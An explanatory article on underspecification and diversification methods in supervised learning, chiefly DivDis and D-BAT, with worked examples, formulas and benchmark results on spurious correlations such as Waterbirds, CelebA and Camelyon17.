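# Training sets of models that fit the same data but disagree elsewhere

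## What does it mean for several solutions to fit the training data equally well?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "tumour" or "healthy" to a microscope image. In supervised learning, a computer builds the classifier from labelled examples. It adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until the network's outputs match the labels, then checks the result on examples held back from the same collection. Ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the labelled examples and produces one model. Often many other models would have matched the labels just as well, and some of them give different answers on inputs unlike those in the collection. Since about 2021, researchers have developed diversification methods, which train several models to fit the same labelled data while making them differ from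 one another.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced one such method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate* and first tried it on a simple two-dimensional problem. Each input is a point in a square, and each label is 0 or 1. The labelled points come from only two quadrants, the upper left, where every label is 0, and the lower right, where every label is 1. The rules "label 1 if the point is right of centre" and "label 1 if the point is below centre" both fit all the labelled points.

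| Quadrant | Label in the training data | "Right of centre" | "Below centre" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper right | none | 1 | 0 |
| Lower left | none | 0 | 1 |

Lee and colleagues stipulated that "right of centre" is the true rule. Nothing in the training data shows this, and a million more points from the same two quadrants would not help. A single labelled point from the upper right would show which of these two rules is true.

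The labelled points are the source data. The target data are unlabelled inputs from a different distribution, here the whole square. This change in distribution, called a distribution shift, causes trouble because it brings in inputs on which the fitting rules disagree. The mix rate is the share of target inputs on which two candidate rules disagree. If the target points are spread evenly over the square, the mix rate of the two rules above is one half. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which an unintended rule agrees with the true one. For two binary rules, the mix rate is one minus that ratio.

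A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in the source data but not after the shift. Lee and colleagues describe a collection of chest X-rays in which many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting the drain, but it will then do badly on patients who haven't been treated yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

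A spurious correlation is complete when the unintended feature predicts every source label as well as the intended feature does, as in the square example. It is incomplete when the source data contain some exceptions, such as a few untreated patients, because the labels then provide at least some evidence against the shortcut.

### The datasets that recur

Most experiments on diversification use a handful of image collections.

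- MNIST-CIFAR stacks a handwritten digit (from the MNIST collection) on a small photograph (from CIFAR-10), so that in the source data a zero always comes with a car and a one always comes with a truck.
- Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds, asks for the type of bird; 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land.
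- CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and in the version that Sagawa and colleagues used the label is hair colour and the correlated attribute is gender.
- Camelyon17, in the form given to it by *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals; the task is to detect tumour in patches from a hospital absent from the training set, where the staining of the slides probably looks different.
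- The "-CC" versions (for "complete correlation") are the work of Lee and colleagues, who deleted the exceptions from the source data, so that Waterbirds-CC has only waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Their CelebA-CC tasks pair other attributes, for example a slightly open mouth with lipstick.

A few exceptions to a correlation may do little to stop a network from relying on it, as results on the original Waterbirds and CelebA datasets show. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 56 show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on the full training set using standard methods, and it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images in the training proportions. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 60.0%. On CelebA the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Yet these networks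 had classified practically all their training images correctly, including the exceptions. A large network can apparently fit 56 exceptions individually while still using the background to classify the other images. In practice, then, the theoretically sharp distinction between complete and incomplete correlation is partly a matter of degree.

### Underspecification

The general name for this condition is underspecification, a term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently elsewhere.

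Several solutions can fit the data equally well even in models much simpler than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day infection and a rate of 0.4 with a five-day infection both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Such pairs fit the early counts equally well, but their later predictions diverge. The paper shows two fitted curves whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on the starting values chosen for it.

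D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older explanation of failure under shift, in which using the wrong feature improves accuracy on the source data. For example, surgeons' ink marks around a suspicious mole reflect a doctor's judgement that may not be recoverable from the rest of the photograph, so the most accurate model on such photographs has to use the ink. In that case, every competent training run should fail in the same way. If the problem is underspecification, runs that look identical on the source data should fail in different ways, which can be tested.

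To test whether models that fit the same data differ elsewhere, researchers can train the same pipeline many times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. They check that the models score alike on held-out source data, then measure how much the scores vary on "stress tests", inputs chosen to expose differences. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated one.

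Pairs of copies also disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, compared with 24.5% of ordinary test images from the same classes. Some of this increase is expected, because the copies classified only about a quarter of ObjectNet images correctly, and with over a hundred classes they could be wrong in many different ways. But their overall accuracy on ObjectNet also varied by more than randomly scattered errors would explain (p = 0.002), while their accuracy on the ordinary test did not (p = 0.203). Some seeds therefore produced better models for ObjectNet, but accuracy on the ordinary test did not show which ones.

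Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, accuracy on source data cannot determine which model to use after a shift. They note that other researchers had suggested otherwise. The conclusion certainly holds for the square, where both rules score 100% on any number of fresh points from the two source quadrants.

### The near-optimal set

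Changing the seed samples a few of the models that fit. To talk about all of them Lee and colleagues define the near-optimal set. Let F be the class of functions under consideration, for example everything a given network can compute, and let L(f) be the expected error of a function f on the source distribution. For a small threshold ε the set is

F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

Lee and colleagues call the set of solutions that fit the training data about equally well the ε-optimal set. Statisticians had already studied nearly the same set under the name "Rashomon set", after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

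Suppose that F contains only straight boundaries through the centre of the square, and that ε is zero. The near-optimal set then consists of every boundary that runs through the two empty quadrants, with label 1 on its lower-right side. These range from the horizontal boundary ("below centre") to the vertical boundary ("right of centre"), with the diagonal in the middle and infinitely many others in between. If F also admits curved and broken boundaries, the set becomes much more varied, because a function can label the two empty quadrants in any way and still belong to it.

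A set like that is awkward to search, so DivDis uses a coarser one. It treats two near-optimal functions as the same if they give the same answer on every input in the target data:

f ~ g if f(x) = g(x) for every x in the target data.

The solutions fall into classes, one for each distinct way of labelling the target inputs. Suppose ten target points lie in the empty quadrants of the square, no two of them in line with the centre. As a straight boundary rotates about the centre from horizontal to vertical, it crosses the points one at a time, and each point changes its label once. The infinite family of straight boundaries therefore reduces to eleven classes. Arbitrary functions give 2^10, or 1,024, classes. Target points in the source quadrants don't add to either count, because all the candidates agree there.

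Under this reduction, whether two rules count as different depends on which target inputs were collected. Rules that differ only on inputs missing from the target data count as one rule. If all the target points had come from the source quadrants, every rule in the set would fall into a single class, including "right of centre" and "below centre". Lee and colleagues regard this dependence as useful because the target data show which differences matter to the user. That is reasonable as long as the target data resemble the inputs the model will be used on.

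### Simplicity bias

The source data may give no reason to prefer one member of the near-optimal set over another, but ordinary training is far from a random draw from that set. Its inductive bias is whatever in the architecture, pretraining and optimiser makes some members more likely than others. The best-studied part of this is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore the rest.

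Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined "easy" for artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. If negative examples have low values of some coordinate and positive examples have high values, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along the coordinate, the boundary needs four pieces. Shah and colleagues then built datasets in which one coordinate was easy and the others were banded, and any one coordinate was enough to predict every label.

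Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network used by replacing a coordinate's value in each test example with one drawn at random, which destroys its relation to the label. Scrambling the easy coordinate in this way reduced the networks to guessing. Scrambling all the banded ones at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and one easy coordinate. Networks trained without the easy coordinate learned the banded ones well, so lack of capacity does not explain this. Shah and colleagues also proved that, for a small network and a three-band version of the data, training leaves the weights on the banded coordinate close to their starting values while those on the easy coordinate grow much larger.

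The MNIST-CIFAR dataset uses real images, each combining a digit, which is the easy feature, with a photograph of a car or truck, which is the hard one. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on it, and scrambling the photographs left their output essentially unchanged. Yet the photographs contain nearly all the information needed, since one of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell cars from trucks using only the photographs.

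The bias can reduce accuracy even without any distribution shift. Shah and colleagues made the easy coordinate noisy, so that it predicted only 95% of labels, and left the banded coordinates perfectly predictive. Fully connected networks still used only the noisy coordinate and stopped at about 95% test accuracy. Searching over learning rates and other training settings did not change this.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a closer account of why training behaves like this, with a proof for inputs that are long lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The true label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, which is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function of logic. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small fraction λ of cases, and the remaining numbers are noise. The shortcut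 is informative on its own, while the first two numbers are informative only in combination.

The network has two layers and is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure, which makes many small corrections to the weights, each based on a fresh batch of examples. The weights on the shortcut grow first, and exponentially fast. The network soon classifies most examples, the ones that obey the shortcut, correctly and by a wide margin. These examples then produce almost no correction, so learning slows and the weights that would encode the true rule stay small. According to the theorem, as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that obey the shortcut and to zero on the exceptions. This happens with roughly as much data as the same kind of network would need to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

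The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as d grows, so it covers only correlations that are complete or nearly so. Waterbirds is more naturally described as having a fixed share of exceptions. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence, which points to a milder outcome in which the network eventually learns the true rule as well, in a separate group of neurons, without forgetting the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that the shortcut is learned first early in training, for a simplified model of learning and under a condition on the relative strength of the two features.

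*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as data compression to predict how more data changes the rule a learner picks. The learner minimizes the combined length of the rule and the corrections for its mistakes. A short rule with many exceptions needs few corrections on a small dataset but many on a large one, so a learner should move from shortcuts to complex features as data accumulate. Networks followed that path on a partly synthetic benchmark. By the same reasoning, more data would not help when the correlation is complete, because a shortcut that makes no mistakes on the source data needs no corrections and the longer rule never gives a shorter total.

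The bias also varies with the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features more evenly, on digit images with an added spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, SGD relied mainly on it and Muon did better. Which feature is easy therefore depends on how strongly each one appears in the input, as well as on the shape of the boundary it needs.

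### Why ordinary ensembles do not help

An obvious way to get several models is to train the same network from different seeds. Combining their predictions gives an ordinary ensemble, which practitioners have long used to improve accuracy. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles did somewhat better than single networks on their artificial datasets but still ignored every complex feature.

This result is compatible with that of D'Amour and colleagues, whose 50 networks differed considerably although only their seeds did, because the two results concern different kinds of choice. Training on clean photographs barely constrains how an image network handles pixelation, so small random differences at the start can change how it does so. When a network can use either a digit or a photograph of a truck, training always pushes it strongly toward the digit. A new seed changes the starting point but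 not how easy the digit is to learn, so every run ends up using it. Averaging the runs then cancels their individual errors but not the shared error of relying on the digit.

Separate training runs tend to reach similar solutions even when no feature is easier to learn than another. Lee and colleagues extended the square to three dimensions, with three equally good coordinates. Independently trained networks all learned a roughly equal mixture of the three, like the diagonal boundary in the square, and none came close to using one coordinate alone.

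On Waterbirds-CC, an ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the ensemble was mostly classifying birds over the "wrong" background by the background. Lee and colleagues then used some labelled target images to pick the better of two independently trained networks, in case one had learned to recognise birds, but worst-group accuracy rose only to 36.0%. It was 82.4% when they trained two models to disagree on the target data and used the same kind of selection.

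## How does DivDis train classifiers that disagree?

DivDis, the method behind the 82.4% result, works in two stages. In the "diversify" stage, it trains several classifiers that all fit the source data but differ on the target data. In the "disambiguate" stage, a person or a program picks one of them, for example by checking them on a few labelled target inputs. Lee and colleagues presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023 and used two classifiers in most of their experiments.

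The classifiers share almost all their weights. One large network, the backbone, turns an input into a list of numbers. Each classifier has its own head, a small output layer that turns those numbers into a probability for each label. An extra classifier therefore adds few weights, whereas an extra member of an ordinary ensemble adds a whole network.

### The objective

Each training step runs a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs through the network. Head i assigns probability p_i(a | x) to label a on input x.

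On the source batch, every head has the usual training loss, the cross-entropy, which is low when the head gives high probability to the correct label:

L_xent(f_i) = average over source examples (x, y) of −log p_i(y | x).

On the target batch there are no correct labels to compare with, so the method compares the heads with one another. It averages their outputs over the batch to get two kinds of proportion:

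P_i(a) = average over target inputs x of p_i(a | x)

P_ij(a, b) = average over target inputs x of p_i(a | x) · p_j(b | x).

When the heads are confident, P_i(a) is the share of target inputs that head i labels a, and P_ij(a, b) is the share that head i labels a while head j labels b. If the two heads' answers are statistically independent, P_ij(a, b) equals P_i(a) · P_j(b) for every pair of labels. The penalty is the mutual information, which measures how far the heads are from that condition:

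L_MI(f_i, f_j) = sum over a and b of P_ij(a, b) · log [ P_ij(a, b) / (P_i(a) · P_j(b)) ].

Mutual information is the amount that one head's answer reveals about the other's. It is never negative, and it is zero only under independence.

The remaining term compares each head's overall label proportions on the target data with a prior p, a set of proportions that the user chooses in advance:

L_reg(f_i) = sum over a of P_i(a) · log [ P_i(a) / p(a) ].

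The full objective for the diversify stage is the weighted sum

Σ_i L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i),

and training adjusts the backbone and all the heads together to lower it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are settings that the user has to choose. Lee and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 in most experiments but to 1,000 on a language task. A step costs roughly twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, because the network processes two batches. Most of that cost is in the backbone, so it hardly depends on the number of heads.

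### The penalty on the square

In the square example, the target points cover all four quadrants evenly. Suppose one head has learned "right of centre" and the other "below centre". Each of the four pairs of outputs occurs in one quadrant, so every P_ij(a, b) is 1/4. Each head outputs 1 on half of the points, so every product P_i(a) · P_j(b) is also 1/4. All the logarithms are therefore log 1, and the mutual information is zero, which means that knowing whether a point is right of centre doesn't help predict whether it is below centre.

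If both heads have learned "right of centre", only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, each on half of the points. The products are still 1/4, so with logarithms to base 2 the sum is 2 × 1/2 × log₂ 2, or one bit. If one head instead answers "right of centre" and the other "left of centre", only (0, 1) and (1, 0) occur, and the sum is again one bit, because each head's answer still determines the other's.

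For any two confident heads that each answer 1 on half of the target inputs and disagree on a share m of them, the penalty in bits is

1 + m log₂ m + (1 − m) log₂(1 − m).

| Pair of heads | Share of target inputs on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" and "right" | 0 | 1 bit |
| "Right" and the diagonal boundary | 1/4 | 0.19 bits |
| "Right" and "below" | 1/2 | 0 |
| "Right" and "left" | 1 | 1 bit |

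Lee and colleagues chose independence over contradiction because a head and its exact opposite use the same feature, even though they disagree on every input. A user who has both has learned about only one coordinate. Full contradiction would also conflict with the labels on the square, since half of the target points lie in quadrants where all fitting rules agree. Independent heads can still fit perfectly in those quadrants.

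Among straight boundaries through the centre, "right" and "below" are the only pair that fits the source data and has zero mutual information over the whole square. A flexible network can represent many more such pairs. One head can label any half of the empty area 1 and the rest 0, in stripes or scattered patches, and the penalty is still zero as long as the other head assigns the opposite labels there. These pairs score as well on the objective as "right" and "below", so if training finds those two rules, the network's inductive bias must be part of the reason.

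Whether the correct pair of classifiers gets a penalty of zero also depends on the mix rate, which is how often the two rules disagree on the target data. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) prove in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that, with balanced labels, the correct pair's penalty is zero only when the mix rate is exactly one half.

### What the prior term prevents

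A head can also be independent of another head by giving the same answer, such as 0, on every target input. The mutual information between the two is then zero. On the square, such a head would misclassify the labelled points in the lower right. On real images, though, a head may be able to give a constant answer on the target data and still fit the labelled data. If slides from a new hospital have visibly different staining, a network can recognise them as target data, label all the source slides correctly and still classify every new slide as healthy.

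With a prior of half and half, the prior term gives a head that labels everything the same a penalty of one bit. It also penalises milder imbalances. Suppose one head labels both empty quadrants of the square 1 and the other labels both 0. They disagree on as many points as "right" and "below" do, and their mutual information is only 0.12 bits, but each head now uses one label three quarters of the time, which adds a penalty of 0.19 bits per head.

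Lee and colleagues call the term optional and suggest using the label proportions of the source data as the prior if the user expects the target proportions to be similar. Leaving the term out lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5% on Waterbirds-CC. On CelebA-CC, leaving it out changed accuracy by less than one point on two of the four tasks and lowered it by five or six points on the other two. The exact prior seems to matter little. On standard Waterbirds, even a prior of 0.1 gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

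The prior term constrains only average predictions, so a head can match a half-and-half prior perfectly by outputting 50% for every target input. Such a head also has zero mutual information with any other head. Daniels and colleagues point out that DivDis has no term that rewards confident predictions on the target data. They argue that this lets heads settle on blends of two features, and they measured relatively poor accuracy on real images when they scored each of the two heads against a different feature.

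### What the heads learn on simple problems

Lee and colleagues tracked two heads during training on the square. For about the first hundred steps, the cross-entropy fell while the mutual information rose, and both heads had nearly the same boundary as an ordinary network. Then the mutual information fell too, and the boundaries moved apart until each head depended on a different coordinate. One head ended up far more accurate on the target data than the ordinary network. On their project page, they describe the penalty as a repulsive force between functions.

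"Diversify and Disambiguate" also trained 20 heads at once, each limited to a straight boundary. Together the boundaries spanned the whole range that fits the source data, from horizontal to vertical, including the diagonal that ordinary training tends to find. No arrangement of 20 straight boundaries can make every pair of heads independent, so the heads spread out over the available range. This is the most direct evidence that DivDis can map a near-optimal set, although this set has only one dimension, the angle of the line.

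In the three-dimensional version, independently trained networks all used a similar mixture of the coordinates, whereas DivDis heads, in sets of two, three and five, came much closer to using a single coordinate each. In another variant, Lee and colleagues added noise to the horizontal coordinate. The true rule then no longer fitted the source data perfectly and was harder to learn than the "below" rule, but one head still recovered it.

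In a harder test, Lee and colleagues examined how many features the method can separate in images. They used a collage dataset in which each input combines four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR photograph. In the source data, each picture alone is enough to predict every label. They then measured how well the best head for each picture performed when the four no longer indicated the same label.

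| Picture that determines the test label | Two heads | Four heads | Network trained on that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Four heads did better than two on every feature, but no head learned much about the photographs, the hardest of the four features. Repulsion between heads evidently reduces simplicity bias but doesn't remove it.

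### Results under complete correlation

For Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues used the original validation images as unlabelled target data, which include waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. They trained two heads and used 16 labelled target images to choose between them.

Two of the methods that Lee and colleagues compared with DivDis were designed for incomplete correlations. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, uses annotations of bird and background to minimise the error on the worst group of training images. JTT, introduced in *Just Train Twice* (2021), trains an ordinary network briefly, collects the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network with extra weight on those images. Both methods rely on exceptions in the source data, and Waterbirds-CC has none. Lee and colleagues also implemented a 2021 method from Teney and colleagues that makes models respond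 to different parts of the input.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one network | 7.0% |
| JTT | 26.5% |
| Teney and colleagues' 2021 method, two models | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble of two | 34.8% |
| The same, with the better network selected | 36.0% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% |
| DivDis, two heads | 82.4% |

The ensemble with selection is the most useful comparison because it rules out DivDis's few target labels as the reason it won. The other rows are less informative. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that JTT and Group DRO could hardly have worked here. Teney and colleagues designed their method for much larger sets of models, up to 96 in their experiments. The gap between one ordinary network (7.0%) and an ensemble of two (34.8%) is also larger than averaging two similar networks should produce, so the experiments probably differed in some other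 setting.

On the other tasks, DivDis usually won by a wide margin, with one exception. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the four CelebA-CC tasks and on MultiNLI-CC, where the network classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the source data, words such as "never" and "nothing" appear in the second sentence only when it contradicts the first.

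| Intended feature / unintended feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open / lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive / smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair / high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up / big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Contradiction / negation words (MultiNLI-CC) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did worse than ordinary training on wavy hair. This is plausibly because hair is already the easier feature to learn in those portraits, so ordinary training mostly picks the intended rule and training the classifiers to disagree only disrupts it. Someone who doesn't know which feature is intended can't tell in advance whether it is the easier one to learn in a given dataset.

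In MNIST-CIFAR, Lee and colleagues treated the photograph as the intended feature. When digit and photograph agreed on every source image, ordinary training, Group DRO and JTT were no more accurate than guessing (50%), while DivDis exceeded 75%. The gap narrowed as they mixed more mismatched pairs into the source data, and it closed when source and target had the same distribution. They also made heat maps of the image regions that most affected each head's output. One head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph, even on images where both gave the same label.

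These results depend heavily on the starting network. Benoit and colleagues reran DivDis on Waterbirds-CC with several architectures and methods of pretraining (earlier training on other images that sets the network's initial weights). The second-best choice was MoCo-v2, which pretrains without labels, and with it the better of two heads reached a worst-group accuracy of only 49.4%. Because they used the test labels to pick that head, the low accuracy means that neither head had learned to recognise birds reliably, not that they picked the wrong one.

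Using more than two heads did not help on Waterbirds-CC. The best head reached 51.7% with three heads, 49.6% with four and 48.4% with five. These differences are well within the variation between runs, but performance declined further as the number of heads grew towards 64. Four heads beat two on the collages, which were built to contain four features. Only two features matter to the Waterbirds-CC test, and if the pretrained network represents birds poorly, a third or fourth head has to rely on the same poor representation.

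### Results on naturally occurring shifts

The complete correlations above are artificial, but Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on a natural one, in the chest X-rays where a drain often accompanies a collapsed lung. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. On patients without a drain, AUC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis. On patients with a drain, it fell from 0.904 to 0.902. The improvement was small, and most of the gap between the two groups remained. Half of the unlabelled images showed a drain, and arranging that balance in practice would require someone to know which images show one.

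The largest experiment used Camelyon17, with 455,954 labelled patches of lymph-node tissue and 600,030 unlabelled ones. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on the unseen hospital. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled data was Noisy Student, which repeatedly trains a network on an earlier network's predictions. It scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues took the figures for these five methods from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021).

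Lee and colleagues' comparison leaves out the highest score in its source, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. SwAV, which pretrains the network on the unlabelled patches before labelled training, reached 91.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points across runs (1.8 for DivDis). The paper also reports that randomly varying the training images, including their colours, raised the score of ordinary training from 70.8% to 82.0% without unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues took their unlabelled patches from the benchmark's validation set, while the other methods used patches from the test hospital. DivDis is therefore about level with the best existing method on this task, possibly with less suitable unlabelled data.

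Camelyon17 is also less useful for understanding how DivDis works than the bird and digit experiments, because it has no second set of labels, like the background labels in Waterbirds, for checking what each head learned. The higher accuracy may come from separating two rules, as the theory suggests, or from a more general benefit of training on images like those in the test set.

### Standard benchmarks and the choice of settings

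The original Waterbirds and CelebA datasets contain exceptions to the correlation, so methods such as JTT can work on them. On these datasets, Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much information a user needs to choose settings such as λ₁ and λ₂. JTT's published scores use the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires annotating the background or the gender as well as the label. Lee and colleagues compared these scores with those obtained when the user chooses settings by average accuracy alone.

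| Worst-group accuracy | JTT, tuned with group annotations | JTT, tuned on average accuracy | DivDis, tuned with group annotations | DivDis, tuned on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

When tuned without group annotations, DivDis did better than JTT on both datasets. With them, JTT was slightly ahead on Waterbirds and 26 points ahead on CelebA. DivDis scored 55.0% on CelebA with either kind of tuning, so group annotations did not help to find better settings, possibly because none of the settings tried was better. *Just Train Twice* reports 47.2% on CelebA for ordinary training and 88.9% for Group DRO, so DivDis closed only a small part of that gap. For a user who can annotate a small validation set, JTT is clearly the better choice on CelebA.

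Lee and colleagues argue that labelled source data alone are enough to tune DivDis. On Waterbirds, they tested a grid of four λ₁ values and four λ₂ values. Settings with high average accuracy on held-out source images also tended to have high worst-group accuracy on the target images. They found the same pattern with a similar grid on CelebA.

That evidence comes from datasets with exceptions, where a head that relies only on the background makes some mistakes on the source data. Under complete correlation, such a head makes no mistakes there, so source accuracy can't reveal the problem. When Daniels and colleagues tested DivDis on five datasets with complete correlation, the held-out source loss was roughly uncorrelated with its error on the target data. Adding the disagreement penalty on held-out target inputs, which requires no target labels, gave a better guide to that error, as long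 as the two rules were close to independent on the target data.

Daniels and colleagues also reran DivDis on standard Waterbirds, choosing settings by this combined loss. Worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, substantially better than the 51.1% from ordinary training in the same setup but well below the 81.0% that Lee and colleagues obtained with labelled target data for tuning. The two heads had not separated cleanly into a bird classifier and a background classifier, since the head that best matched the background identified it correctly on 72.9% of test images, compared with 63.1% for ordinary training.

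## How does D-BAT force a second model to contradict the first?

D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) starts with an ordinarily trained model and trains a second one to fit the same source data but give opposite answers on the target data. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues developed the method in parallel with DivDis and described it in *Agree to Disagree* (2022). They preferred separate networks to heads on a shared backbone because a shared backbone may discard a hard feature early in training, and no head can then recover it.

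### The worst-case argument

A user wants to know how often the first model, h₁, is wrong on the target data, but has no target labels. Let d(f, g) be the share of target inputs on which models f and g give different labels, and let N be the near-optimal set, here limited to the models with the lowest possible source error. Suppose that some rule r is right on both distributions. Then r belongs to N, and the first model's target error is d(h₁, r). That distance can't exceed the distance from h₁ to the farthest member of N:

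target error of h₁ = d(h₁, r) ≤ max over h in N of d(h₁, h).

The right-hand side contains no target labels. One can estimate it by training a second model to fit the source data and disagree with h₁ on as many target inputs as possible.

On the square, suppose h₁ is "below centre" and the true rule is "right of centre". Then h₁ is wrong throughout the two empty quadrants, so its error is 1/2. Any model that fits the source labels can differ from h₁ only in those quadrants, so the bound is also 1/2, and "right of centre" reaches it.

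The second model is also useful as a candidate in its own right. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the source data don't determine the correct one for a share u of the target inputs. If h₂ contradicts h₁ on all of these inputs, exactly one model is right on each. Their error rates then add up to u, so the better model is wrong on at most u/2 of the target inputs. A user still has to find out which model is better.

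The argument fails if no rule is right on both distributions. For example, the models that best fit the photographs of moles all use the surgeon's ink marks. On new photographs without ink, they might all predict "benign", and the largest disagreement among them would be close to zero even if they missed every melanoma. Pagliardini and colleagues defend the assumption that some rule is right on both distributions by arguing that without it, nobody should expect a model to generalise to the target data.

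Even when the assumption holds, the bound can be too loose to be much use for judging h₁. If N contains arbitrary functions, one of them contradicts h₁ everywhere in the empty quadrants. The bound is then 1/2 for every first model, including the correct one, and it measures only how much of the target data the source labels leave undetermined. Judging a particular model requires restricting which functions N contains.

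Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, considered only rivals that are linear functions of the tested network's features or outputs. Their bound on target error is the source error, plus the rival's disagreement with the tested model on the target data, minus its disagreement on the source data, plus an allowance for sampling error. The bound requires the difference between these two disagreements to be at least as large for the rival they find as for the true labeling rule.

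Across shifts drawn from 11 image datasets, the version that uses the network's outputs gave a valid bound 98.9% of the time. The bound was conservative, and the predicted accuracy differed from the true accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. The most accurate earlier estimator was off by only 6.7 points, but it overestimated accuracy on 70% of the shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound held only 75% of the time for networks trained to make source and target inputs indistinguishable. They had expected it to hold less often for these networks, because such training removes the features that a rival model would need to disagree.

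### From a constraint to a penalty

No practical procedure can search N exactly, so D-BAT replaces the requirement that h₂ belong to N with a weighted sum:

loss of h₂ = average classification loss on source data + α × average agreement with h₁ on target data.

The user chooses the weight α. Training can now trade some of the second model's accuracy on the source data for more disagreement with h₁. The disagreement may then exceed the true maximum over N, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. If α is too small or training stops early, the disagreement may fall short of the maximum, and the estimate is then no longer an upper bound. Rosenfeld and Garg's formula is less affected by the first problem because it subtracts the two models' disagreement on the source data.

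The two terms conflict where source and target inputs overlap, because one trains the second model to match the labels and the other trains it to contradict the first model on the same kind of input. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, studied this conflict in Rosenfeld and Garg's method. On artificial two-dimensional data, as the overlap grew, the rival began to contradict the tested model even on source inputs, and it disagreed on the target data more than necessary.

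Mishra and Liu then trained a separate classifier to tell source from target inputs and used it to give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. On real datasets, this cut the average error of the accuracy estimates from 15.3 to 11.9 points, though the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%.

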